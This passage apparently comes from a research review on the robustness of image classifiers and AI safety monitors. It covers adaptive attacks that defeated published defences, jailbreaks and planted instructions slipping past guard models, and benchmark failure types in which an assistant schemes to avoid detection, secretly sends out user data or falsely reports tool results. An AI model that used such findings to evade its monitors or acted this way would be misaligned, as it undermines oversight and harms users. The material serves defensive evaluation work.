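Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple mathematical model, which also shows why an opponent would break it. Two classes of input form two round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary. If the centre of a cloud lies z standard deviations from the boundary, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(z), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. In a simplified version, a shift moves the cloud by b standard deviations in some direction, and only the part of the movement that points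 towards the boundary affects accuracy:

accuracy after the shift = Φ(z − b × c)

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the shift and the shortest route to the boundary. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost at a right angle to any particular route, so c is typically only about 1/√d in size. For a classifier with 99% accuracy (z = 2.33), a shift of b = 3 and 10,000 dimensions, a random shift has a c of about 0.01, and accuracy falls only to 98.9% even if the shift points toward the boundary. An opponent who knows the classifier can choose a shift of the same size with c = 1, which reduces accuracy to 25%.

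The full model also lets the shift change the distance between the clouds and their spread, which determines the line's slope. Classifiers stay near the line because the direction of the shift does not depend on them. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can become highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. They did not measure this on real pictures because they considered it already known that accuracy under worst-case pixel changes does not follow a line. Models trained in the ordinary way have little or no accuracy under these changes, while several special training methods give some.

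Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked both kinds of robustness during training in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They trained a pretrained vision model further on new tasks, using seven methods and six datasets, to produce 231 models. On a dataset of 256 object types, ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps for most methods. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 25% around step 400, then fell to about 10%. Accuracy on shifted pictures, such as clip art for a model trained on photographs, rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off. The two kinds of robustness were measured on different datasets, so the curves are not directly comparable, but a developer who used a natural-shift score to decide when to stop training could easily stop well after resistance to attack had peaked.

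### What changes when the training changes

Comparisons across models do not show whether improving one kind of robustness changes the other. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied this by comparing twenty adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones. Ten were trained against attacks that limited the total change to a picture (a Euclidean budget), and ten against attacks that limited the change to each pixel value (a per-pixel budget).

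The adversarially trained models relied more on backgrounds than the ordinary models did. One test pastes an object onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a random one. With random backgrounds, nine of the ten Euclidean models and five of the ten per-pixel models lost more accuracy than the ordinary models. One Euclidean ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart. In another test, 95% of the training pictures showed land birds on land or water birds on water. When the test pictures reversed this pairing, accuracy dropped more for all ten Euclidean models and six of the per-pixel models than for the ordinary model of the same size.

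Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference between the two budgets with a linear model. In a simplified case, a model can recognise a bird by its shape or by its background, and either cue works equally well in the training data. If the model gives shape a weight of 1 and ignores the background, an attacker with a Euclidean budget of ε can change its output by ε. If it gives each cue a weight of one half, the attacker has to divide the budget between them and can change the output by only

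ε × √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 ε

Adversarial training against a Euclidean budget therefore pushes the model to use the background too. Under a per-pixel budget, the attacker can change both cues by the full ε, which changes the output by 0.5ε + 0.5ε = ε, so using the background gives no protection. Using the background helps if its cue has a larger scale and so needs less weight.

Later theory narrows this result. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find that the trade-off persists in many cases, but that training on per-pixel perturbations can improve robustness to shift if the misleading cue is only moderately common in the training data or the genuine cue is easy to learn. Their experiments used simulated data, so they do not overturn the results on photographs, but they may help explain why the per-pixel models gave such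 mixed results.

Other evidence shows that adversarial training can help under natural shift. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, Taori and colleagues found an adversarially trained model with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities and found that adversarial training improved robustness both to attack and to new kinds of picture, but lowered ordinary accuracy. They measured robustness to new kinds of picture by dividing accuracy on those pictures by ordinary accuracy, so part of that improvement could come from the drop in ordinary accuracy.

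The results probably differ because the tests change different things. Hesse and colleagues used renditions, sketches, silhouettes and similar pictures, which mostly keep an object's shape but change its texture. They found that adversarial training makes models rely more on shape. Moayeri and colleagues changed the background instead. A defense against one kind of attacker can therefore raise or lower a natural-shift score, depending on which cues the test changes.

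A developer who hopes that improving performance under natural shift will also protect against opponents needs evidence that it does. Hesse and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on a larger version of it. Training on the larger version improved nearly all the qualities they measured but made transformers, a newer type of network, less robust to attack.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 study of 36 vision models, reports that ten times as much training data reduces the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduces it by 13.4%. These results don't necessarily contradict the previous point, because they provide little evidence about attacks computed to defeat a particular model. The study's attacks include random perturbations, geometric masks, standard corruptions and the pictures in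 ImageNet-R, and other researchers use the last two to test distribution shift without an opponent.

### CLIP under both kinds of shift

CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, shows how much the two kinds of robustness can differ. It learned from 400 million image-text pairs and can classify pictures without further training on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reported that CLIP narrowed the gap in accuracy between ImageNet and other natural pictures by up to 75%.

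*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of CLIP alongside standard ImageNet models with the same architecture. The table below shows the accuracy figures for the ResNet-50 pair. In the last three rows, attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Test | Standard ResNet-50 | CLIP ResNet-50 |
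|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 76.1% | 59.9% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 35.1% | 60.5% |
| Sketches | 22.2% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| Name of a wrong object written on the picture | 68.7% | 22.6% |
| Attacks computed on a different model (average of four) | 52.0% | 52.9% |
| Attacks using the tested model's outputs (average of two) | 58.8% | 30.2% |
| Iterative attack with full access to the model | 0.1% | 0.0% |

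CLIP did much better on renditions and sketches, despite scoring lower on ordinary pictures. Its lead on ImageNet-A is less meaningful, because the makers of that set chose pictures that a standard ResNet-50 misclassified.

The attack results depend on whether the attack is adapted to the model being tested. Attacks computed on a different model lowered CLIP's accuracy by about 7 points and the standard model's by about 24, which makes CLIP look more robust. Attacks that used the tested model's own outputs lowered CLIP's accuracy by about 30 points and the standard model's by about 17. One likely reason for the difference is that the other model was a larger ResNet, so errors found on it may carry over more easily to the standard model than to CLIP. With full access to the tested model, the attack reduced the accuracy of both to about zero, but the smallest change that worked on CLIP was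 typically between a tenth and a half the size of the one needed for the standard model. The pattern was similar for a pair of vision transformers, where CLIP led by 27 points on ImageNet-R but trailed by 32 under attacks that used the tested model's outputs.

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) tested CLIP against an attack algorithm that had full access to the model and could change each colour value by at most one level, the smallest possible change. The attack cut accuracy on ImageNet from 59.7% to 1.2%, and average accuracy across 16 datasets from 61.5% to 2.7%. With a limit of four levels, average accuracy fell to 0.09%. Random noise of up to four levels left ImageNet accuracy at 59.3%. This fits the geometry that Ford and colleagues describe, in which random noise mostly points away from the nearest error.

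Some of CLIP's apparent robustness to natural shift may come from having seen similar pictures in training. When Wang and colleagues removed test pictures that resembled images in a known part of CLIP's training data, its accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell.

A model's score under a natural shift may not hold even when the same shift becomes slightly stronger. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on handwritten digits with little or no noise and tested them at ten increasing noise levels. The best networks from ordinary training averaged 77.8% accuracy at the fourth level and 47.7% at the fifth. They also found that CLIP, after adaptation to a new task, could lose a disproportionate amount of accuracy under a mild shift that was rare in its original training data.

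### Pixel budgets and human opponents

CLIP shows that good performance under natural shift does not guarantee good performance under attack. The size of the effect does not carry over to AI monitors, because the attacks differ in what they may change, and a change in pixel brightness and a paraphrase cannot be measured on the same scale. An attack on an image classifier usually has to leave the picture looking almost the same, whereas someone trying to get a harmful request past a monitor can reword it completely.

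Attackers' access also differs, and the image experiments may be too pessimistic in this respect. Full access to a classifier lets an algorithm calculate the most damaging direction in which to change each picture. The standard ResNet-50 kept 0.1% accuracy against the attack with full access and 58.8% against attacks that worked from its outputs. An outside user of an AI system may have even less information than those output-based attacks use, learning only whether a request was blocked or answered.

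The scoring also differs. An ImageNet attack can succeed by causing any of 999 wrong answers, while an attack on a monitor has to lower a harmful input's score below a threshold that the operator can move. Accuracy under attack on ImageNet therefore does not estimate a monitor's miss rate at a given false positive rate.

None of these experiments includes a human opponent who pursues a goal and changes approach based on what works. The test with written words comes closest, because anyone could carry it out with a pen, but it places the words at random and never adjusts them to the model's response. The attack algorithms do adjust, but they follow a procedure that researchers fixed in advance, often with only 10 or 15 steps. The measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under a better attack. For several published defences, accuracy fell far below that limit once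 other researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

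## Re-tests of published defences by adaptive attack

In a re-test, researchers take a defence whose developers reported good results against existing attacks, obtain the code or rebuild it, and test it with an adaptive attack. They keep to the original threat model, so their attack may change an image no more than the developers allowed. Because only the attack is new, any drop in the score shows how much the first result depended on the choice of attack. One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed attack shows only that these researchers did not find an attack that works.

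Three re-tests between 2017 and 2020 covered 32 defences, nearly all for image classifiers. The new attacks defeated 30 of them at least partly.

### Ten detectors of adversarial inputs

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. These detectors work alongside an image classifier and reject images that someone appears to have altered. They are the closest early analogue of AI monitors, although a monitor must catch harmful content whether or not anyone has disguised it.

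The first test assumed an attacker who did not know about the detector but used a stronger attack algorithm than most of the developers had used. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than reported. One of them took the activations of the classifier's inner layers as input, much as an activation probe does with a language model. It caught 99% of simple attacks, but against the stronger algorithm the best version the testers could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of unaltered pictures.

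Other detectors did well until the attacker took them into account. One design gave a classifier of handwritten digits an extra category for altered pictures, and it caught 98.5% of the stronger attacks. An attacker with full knowledge of the design succeeded every time, changing the pictures only 10% more on average than without the defence. An attacker who knew the design but had to train a separate copy on different data succeeded 98% of the time.

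The most resistant detector ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged pictures whose label kept changing. It still caught 60% of the altered pictures from the first attack designed to evade it, but a better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attack, they would have greatly overestimated the detector, even though that attack was adaptive. On small colour photographs, the detector forced the successful attack to make changes about five times as large, but these were still too small for people to see.

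The least effective of the ten designs used a second neural network, or extra layers, to recognise altered pictures. Guard models are also neural networks, so this result is a reason for caution about them, though it does not show how often they fail.

### Re-tests in 2018 and 2020

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The paper's attacks defeated six completely and one partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, kept the robustness their developers had claimed.

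*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences that developers tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The paper nevertheless presents better attacks on all 13 defences it examines, most of which proved no more robust than an undefended model.

The results in the table are for small colour photographs, except in the third row, which uses ImageNet pictures. The figures are accuracy under attack, except in the last row.

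| Year of re-test | What the defence does | Reported score | Score after re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Re-encodes pixel values, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| 2018 | Cleans the picture with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| 2018 | Resizes and pads the picture at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| 2020 | Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.2% |
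| 2020 | Combines several networks trained to differ | 48% | 0% |
| 2020 | Averages over mixtures with other pictures | about 57% | 44% |
| 2020 | Uses adversarially trained detectors, at a 5% false positive rate | 55% | 37% |
| 2020 | Flags pictures whose scores shift in noise (share of attacks flagged) | 71% | 0% |

A developer who relied on the first reported scores would also have ranked some defences wrongly. Re-encoding pixel values combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, while Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for adversarial training alone. In the re-test, the combination scored 30%, so adding the re-encoding had made the classifier worse.

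### Why the first scores misled

Many developers had tested their defences against attacks that already existed. A detector can then learn a quirk of those attacks that an opponent does not need to reproduce. One 2017 detector relied on a statistical difference between original and altered pictures of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the pictures' borders, which are almost always black in the originals. The usual attacks lightened the borders slightly, so an attacker could avoid detection by leaving them alone. The difference was also absent from colour photographs.

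Other developers ran a search against their own defence, but the search stalled. Most attack algorithms calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error, take a small step in the most damaging direction, and repeat. If a defence rounds off pixel values, the calculation may show no effect. If it changes the picture at random, the result differs each time, and if it adds a very long chain of computations, the result can shrink to almost nothing. There are still errors nearby, but the calculation doesn't help the algorithm find them. Athalye and colleagues found this problem in seven of the nine defences from 2018.

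A search can also be too short. The original evaluation of the networks trained to differ used a ten-step attack. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 10% with 250 steps and to 7% when they repeated the attack three times on each picture. Adding a different kind of search brought it to 0%.

By 2020, a common fault in tests of defences was that the adaptive attack had the wrong goal. One defence had a separate detector for each category of object. Its developers' attack tried to fool all the detectors at once, although an attacker only had to fool the one for the category that the classifier wrongly chose. Tramèr and colleagues had initially expected this defence to withstand their attacks, but when they corrected the goal, its accuracy fell from 30% to 11% at a 5% false positive rate.

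### Signs of a weak test

Some results are hard to explain unless the attack is malfunctioning. Athalye and colleagues list several:

- The error rate does not rise as the attacker's budget grows, or stays below 100% when the budget is unlimited.
- One large step causes more errors than many small ones.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Random changes reveal errors near a picture where the search found none.

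Such signs can appear in a defence's own published results. The pixel re-encoding defence was reported to have 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access, but 67% against attacks computed on a different model. An attacker with full access could have used the second set of attacks, so the true accuracy against that attacker could not have been above 67%.

Another defence from the 2020 re-test had a reported accuracy of almost 40% on ten categories when an attacker could change every pixel's brightness by half the full range. That change can turn any picture plain grey, which would leave the classifier guessing, with about 10% accuracy. The developers had taken the decline in accuracy at large limits as evidence of real robustness. Under a properly working attack, accuracy at a much smaller limit fell from 57% to under 5%.

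A test that shows none of these signs can still be weak, because an attack can behave normally without being the best one available. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points to flaws in how researchers assess attacks and presents AttackBench, a standard comparison for finding the attacks that come closest to the worst case.

Similar checks could apply to monitors. The miss rate should normally rise when testers get more attempts or more information about the monitor, and if it does not, their search may have stalled. The check with an unlimited budget is harder to apply. An attacker who can change everything about a picture can always cause an error, but someone trying to get past a monitor must still send a request that produces harmful help, so there is no known miss rate that the attack should reach.

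### Why detecting altered inputs is hard

Many researchers had expected it to be easier to detect an altered picture than to classify it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a close connection between the two tasks. Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust up to distance ε. This means that it accepts an original picture and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. A classifier that never rejects anything, but is robust up to ε/2, can then be built in two steps:

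1. Run the detector on the picture. If it accepts the picture, use its label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 for a picture that it accepts, and use that picture's label.

If an attacker has moved an original picture x by at most ε/2, the search in step 2 must find something, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Whatever the search finds is within ε/2 of the attacker's picture, and therefore within ε of x. The detector accepts only correctly labelled pictures within that distance, so the label is right. Error-correcting codes follow the same principle, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

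Step 2 would take far too much computation, so Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether reported results are plausible. One detector's reported figures implied 75% accuracy at a distance of 2.9. By the theorem, they also implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30% at that distance. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Either their developers had unknowingly made a breakthrough or they had overestimated their detectors. Later attacks defeated many of these detectors.

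This inference assumes that extra computation alone would not produce much more robust classifiers, which the theorem does not establish. Tramèr cites evidence that the main shortage is training data. Defences with mathematical guarantees also fit the predicted factor of two. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a given budget, and a detector had 37% at twice that budget.

The theorem applies to any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including the number of edits to a text. It suggests that adding an out-of-distribution detector, which rejects strange inputs, could roughly double the number of edits that a monitoring system withstands, but would be unlikely to do much better without an advance in classification itself. The result has little bearing on an attacker who writes a new request from scratch, because there is no original text from which to count edits.

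### Objections to the re-tests

The researchers in the 2018 study are unlikely to have picked weak defences, because they covered every defence at the conference that claimed robustness against attackers with full access, apart from two with mathematical guarantees. Tramèr and colleagues chose which defences to test, but only from papers accepted at three leading conferences, and they took one example of each idea. They published the results for every defence they selected. The developers of 12 of the 13 defences confirmed that the new attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

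Researchers tend to publish a defence because it scored well, and a faulty test can produce a good score. Published defences may therefore have more inflated scores than a monitor whose developer had no incentive to publish. The re-tests are good evidence that a high score against existing attacks can be badly wrong, but the proportion of 30 out of 32 is not a reliable estimate of the chance that any given monitor will fail.

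A successful attack does not by itself show how often a defence fails, but an accuracy of 0% means that the attack found an error near every test picture it tried to alter, so those failures were not isolated. The studies do not estimate how often real attackers would find such errors, which would require field observation. They also mostly disregard how much time or how many attempts an attack needs. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That is reasonable when the attacker has a private copy of the classifier, but less so when a monitor's operator can close an account after a few flagged attempts.

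The threat models may also be unrealistic. Gilmer and colleagues argue that most papers on defences study "abstract, toy games" with no specific link to security. In one of their examples, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match try to avoid automatic detection by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Their viewers tolerate these obvious changes, and a defence against invisible changes would not stop the streamers.

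Carlini and colleagues accept that restricting attackers to small changes does not match real threats well, but reply that a classifier that fails under this restriction will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. Their argument holds for the kinds of change allowed, since an attacker with more freedom can still make the small changes, but not for access, because most of the re-tests gave the attacker more access than an outside user normally has. The 98% success rate with a separately trained copy shows that full access was not always necessary, but that attacker still knew the design and had similar training data.

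Some defences held up when re-tested. In 2021 Tramèr said that adversarial training was the only defence without a mathematical guarantee to have held up over time. The two defences that kept their scores in 2018 had been published with relatively modest claims, and the weaker of them retained only 15% accuracy at a smaller budget. Its developers had already tested it with a strong attack, which left fewer weaknesses for a re-test to find. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to larger models, lowers ordinary accuracy and does not protect against kinds of attack outside its training. The last limitation matters most for monitors, because their developers cannot list every way of rewording a request.

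### Re-testing language-model defences

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that adaptive attacks had bypassed. It predicts fewer outside re-tests of language-model defences, because the models are expensive to run and the available attacks are inefficient. Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported attack success rates above 90% against most of 12 recent language-model defences. The original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the 12.

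Such re-tests are more likely to become routine if AI can do much of the work. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could test every defence thoroughly. The best tool then available had been run on four of the 13 defences they re-tested, and it only partly defeated two that they broke completely. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for image-classifier defences. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, defeated 75% of the defences implemented in simplified teaching code but only 13% of those implemented in the original research code. AI models have become much better at software work since then, so automated re-tests could probably defeat more defences now.

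## Benchmarks of AI monitors under natural shift

Researchers often score AI monitors on benchmarks, fixed test sets that differ from the monitors' training data. The results show how often monitors fail when no adversary is choosing the inputs, and several studies also examine why.

### MOOD and its restricted training set

A fair test under natural shift requires knowing what data the monitor was trained on. This is hard to know for public guard models because their developers train them on very large amounts of safety data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of these models on 1,445 prompts. The model with the highest overall accuracy scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% on new prompts. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the training data, in which case the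 higher score partly reflects memorization. The new prompts may also have been harder, and the two scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own monitors. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), includes a restricted training set that leaves out several known kinds of failure. They also chose this design because a benchmark of failures new to today's guard models would probably have soon gone out of date, as developers trained the next generation on those failures.

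To build the training set, the team took users' prompts from an existing dataset and had a language model answer them with a specified level of harmful intent. Another model then scored how harmful each answer was. Monitors are allowed to train only on these conversations and a set of ordinary instruction-following examples. But they start from a pretrained language model whose training data may well have covered jailbreaks or insecure code, so they are not fully isolated from the held-out failures. Feng and colleagues argue that guard models learn what counts as harmful mostly from training after pretraining. They also had a language model check the labelled training conversations for the held-out failures. It reported matches in 0.3% to 7.8% of the conversations it checked, depending on the failure, and the team attributes most of these to the checker's mistakes.

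MOOD has seven held-out kinds of failure. In four of them, the user's side of the conversation also differs from the training data:

- jailbreaks
- false claims about tools, where the assistant pretends that a failed or nonexistent tool worked
- hidden tool use, such as secretly sending a user's data to somebody else
- insecure code

The other three pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar answers. In "scheming", the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection. In "extreme sycophancy", it flatters the user instead of answering truthfully, and in "controlling", it subtly steers the user towards harmful choices.

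### How out-of-distribution detectors work

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether a conversation, regardless of its label, resembles the training data. Feng and colleagues tested whether adding such a detector to a guard model would catch failures that the guard model had not learned to recognise.

One of their detectors uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually appeared, the usual definition is

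perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n )

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The team trained a language model to predict safe conversations from the training set, so unfamiliar conversations should have a higher perplexity.

Another detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of safe training conversations:

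distance = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

Here h is the list of activations in the guard model's final layer at the last token, and μ is the average of h over safe training conversations. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Suppose there are only two activations, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A conversation with activations (2, 2) is at distance 2.1, while one with (2, −2) is at distance 8.9. Each activation is equally unusual on its own in both conversations, but the training conversations almost never combine a high first activation with a low second one.

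To combine the two kinds of monitor, the team added the scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × detector score

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar harmful conversations, so they never used the held-out failures to tune it.

### Results on MOOD

The table shows the recall of guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model, at a 1% false positive rate on familiar safe conversations.

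| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
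| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rises from 39% to 45%, but that average includes the familiar harmful conversations in the first row. Over the seven held-out sets alone, recall rises from 31% to 38% with Mahalanobis distance and to 39% with both detectors. Jailbreaks account for more than two fifths of the improvement with both detectors. The gain also shrinks at stricter thresholds. When the monitors could flag only 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, adding either or both detectors raised the paper's average by at most about 2 points.

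The detectors fail in different ways. Perplexity works well on sycophantic answers because many of their words are surprising, but a false claim about a tool may contain only a few surprising words, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them. To study the Mahalanobis detector, the team plotted the activations of a larger guard model. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, running from safe to harmful. Sycophantic and controlling conversations lay along the same line, so little distinguished them from familiar ones. Conversations with tools or code lay further away, and recall on them grew more in relative terms but stayed below 10%.

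This fits a broader criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which argues that detectors of this type wrongly equate a large distance between activations with being outside the training distribution. The paper finds that larger models and more data do not remove the resulting errors. Feng and colleagues likewise note that a model's activations may not preserve distinctions that were irrelevant in its training data.

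Adding detectors compared well with using a larger guard model. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter model without detectors. The smaller system was much better on scheming (43% against 25%) but worse on controlling (74% against 86%). Recall generally rose with size among the Qwen models, but in the Gemma family most combinations with a detector did worse at 27 billion parameters than at 9 billion, possibly because the team had not tuned the training for the largest model.

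An out-of-distribution detector also flags harmless conversations that differ from its training data. On harmless conversations in Swahili, the guard model alone raised no false alarms, while the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. After the team added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, the rate dropped to 7.6% and average recall on harmful conversations stayed the same. The 1% false positive rate therefore applies only to familiar traffic. When harmless users change language or topic, an operator could see far more false alarms until someone adds examples of the change to the training data.

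More varied training data helped with some failures but not others. The team trained a single guard model on six of the seven held-out sets and tested it on the seventh. They also trained six separate guard models on one extra set each, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. The single model caught 82% of scheming conversations, compared with 58% for the six separate models together. For jailbreaks, the single model caught 61% and the separate models caught 69%. The two approaches were within 3 percentage points of each other on four of the seven sets. The comparison somewhat favours the separate models, because six monitors that each flag 1% of harmless conversations could flag up to 6% between them.

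### Leaving out one dataset at a time

MOOD holds out kinds of failure, but a benchmark can also hold out whole datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), an ICLR workshop paper, does this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 harmful and harmless inputs. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, a researcher trains a classifier on all the datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Standard cross-validation instead splits every dataset, so the classifier trains on examples from the same sources as its test examples.

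A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when Fomin left whole datasets out of training, a difference of 8.4 points. Across four language models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The 0.912 was calculated from the pooled scores of classifiers trained on different data, so part of the drop may occur because scores rise or fall together from one dataset to the next. This would still cause errors for an operator with a fixed threshold.

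Results for individual datasets varied much more. At its default threshold, the Llama probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench, two widely used collections. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of one harmless dataset and 17% of another, made up of business emails. A probe on Llama and a probe on a small Qwen model both scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, but on a set of attacks on AI agents, the Llama probe caught 98.9% and the Qwen probe caught none.

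Cross-validation gives such high scores partly because many datasets contain only one class. Six of the datasets Fomin used were entirely harmful and five entirely harmless, so a classifier can label their inputs correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. A separate classifier identified an input's dataset from the model's internal features with 96.6% accuracy.

Fomin also looked for individual features that work as shortcuts. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. A classifier trained on these features gives each feature j a weight w_j. Fomin compared this with the weight w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ that the feature receives when dataset i is missing:

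retention = the lowest value of w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j over all datasets i

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is missing, its retention is 3%, so almost all of its apparent value came from that dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention of 50% or less. In a larger model, the share was 44%. For the first model, the share ranges from 14% to 56% under stricter and looser cut-offs.

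These shortcuts do not necessarily cause the drop in AUROC. When Fomin removed the 14 features, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, because the classifier used other features in their place. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data did not eliminate the drop either.

Fomin's comparison with existing monitors shows how much a monitor's score depends on the type of attack tested. Every row except the last gives the share of harmful inputs that each monitor flagged.

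| Type of input | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | Prompted Llama | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 37% | 97% | 86% | 65% |
| Jailbreaks | 49% | 29% | 60% | 60% |
| Instructions planted in other data | 37% | 27% | 7% | 53% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100% | 15% | 32% | 69% |
| Harmless inputs flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

LlamaGuard is the best of the four on plain harmful requests and the worst on jailbreaks. The two rows contain different requests, so the gap does not measure the effect of turning a plain harmful request into a jailbreak. But a developer who tested only on plain harmful requests would greatly overestimate LlamaGuard's protection against jailbreaks. For the prompted model, the wording of the instruction mattered as much as the choice of monitor. Across four instructions, the model's detection rate for planted instructions ranged from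 11% to 93%, and its false positive rate rose from 1.4% to 18.9%.

Accidental change can also reverse the ranking of monitors. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a competition to classify AI reasoning texts as safe or unsafe. The training texts were long and in one language, while the test texts were short and in more than 15 languages. On validation data, a fine-tuned language model had the best F1 score (a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct), at 0.83, compared with 0.79 for a simpler method based on word frequencies. On the test data, the fine-tuned model scored 0.45 and the simpler method scored 0.50.

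Other researchers have since adopted leave-one-dataset-out testing. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses it to study whether a second model can predict when a guard model is wrong. Two of its three methods based on worked examples improved accuracy on 11 of 13 held-out datasets, so some errors are predictable even on unfamiliar data.

### Surface patterns in place of harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested more directly what probes learn. They trained each probe on one harmless dataset and one harmful one. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same two datasets, but 56 to 99 points lower on two other harmful datasets. Probes on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, for example, caught 0.5% of HarmBench examples when trained on one dataset and 13% when trained on another.

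The team then ran experiments to find out why. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy within the original datasets. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to separate the classes in those datasets, but this doesn't show that the probes rely on it.

A stronger test replaced the harmful content of each request and kept its grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless questions. When the researchers paraphrased the same questions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had apparently learned how harmful requests in the training data were phrased. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

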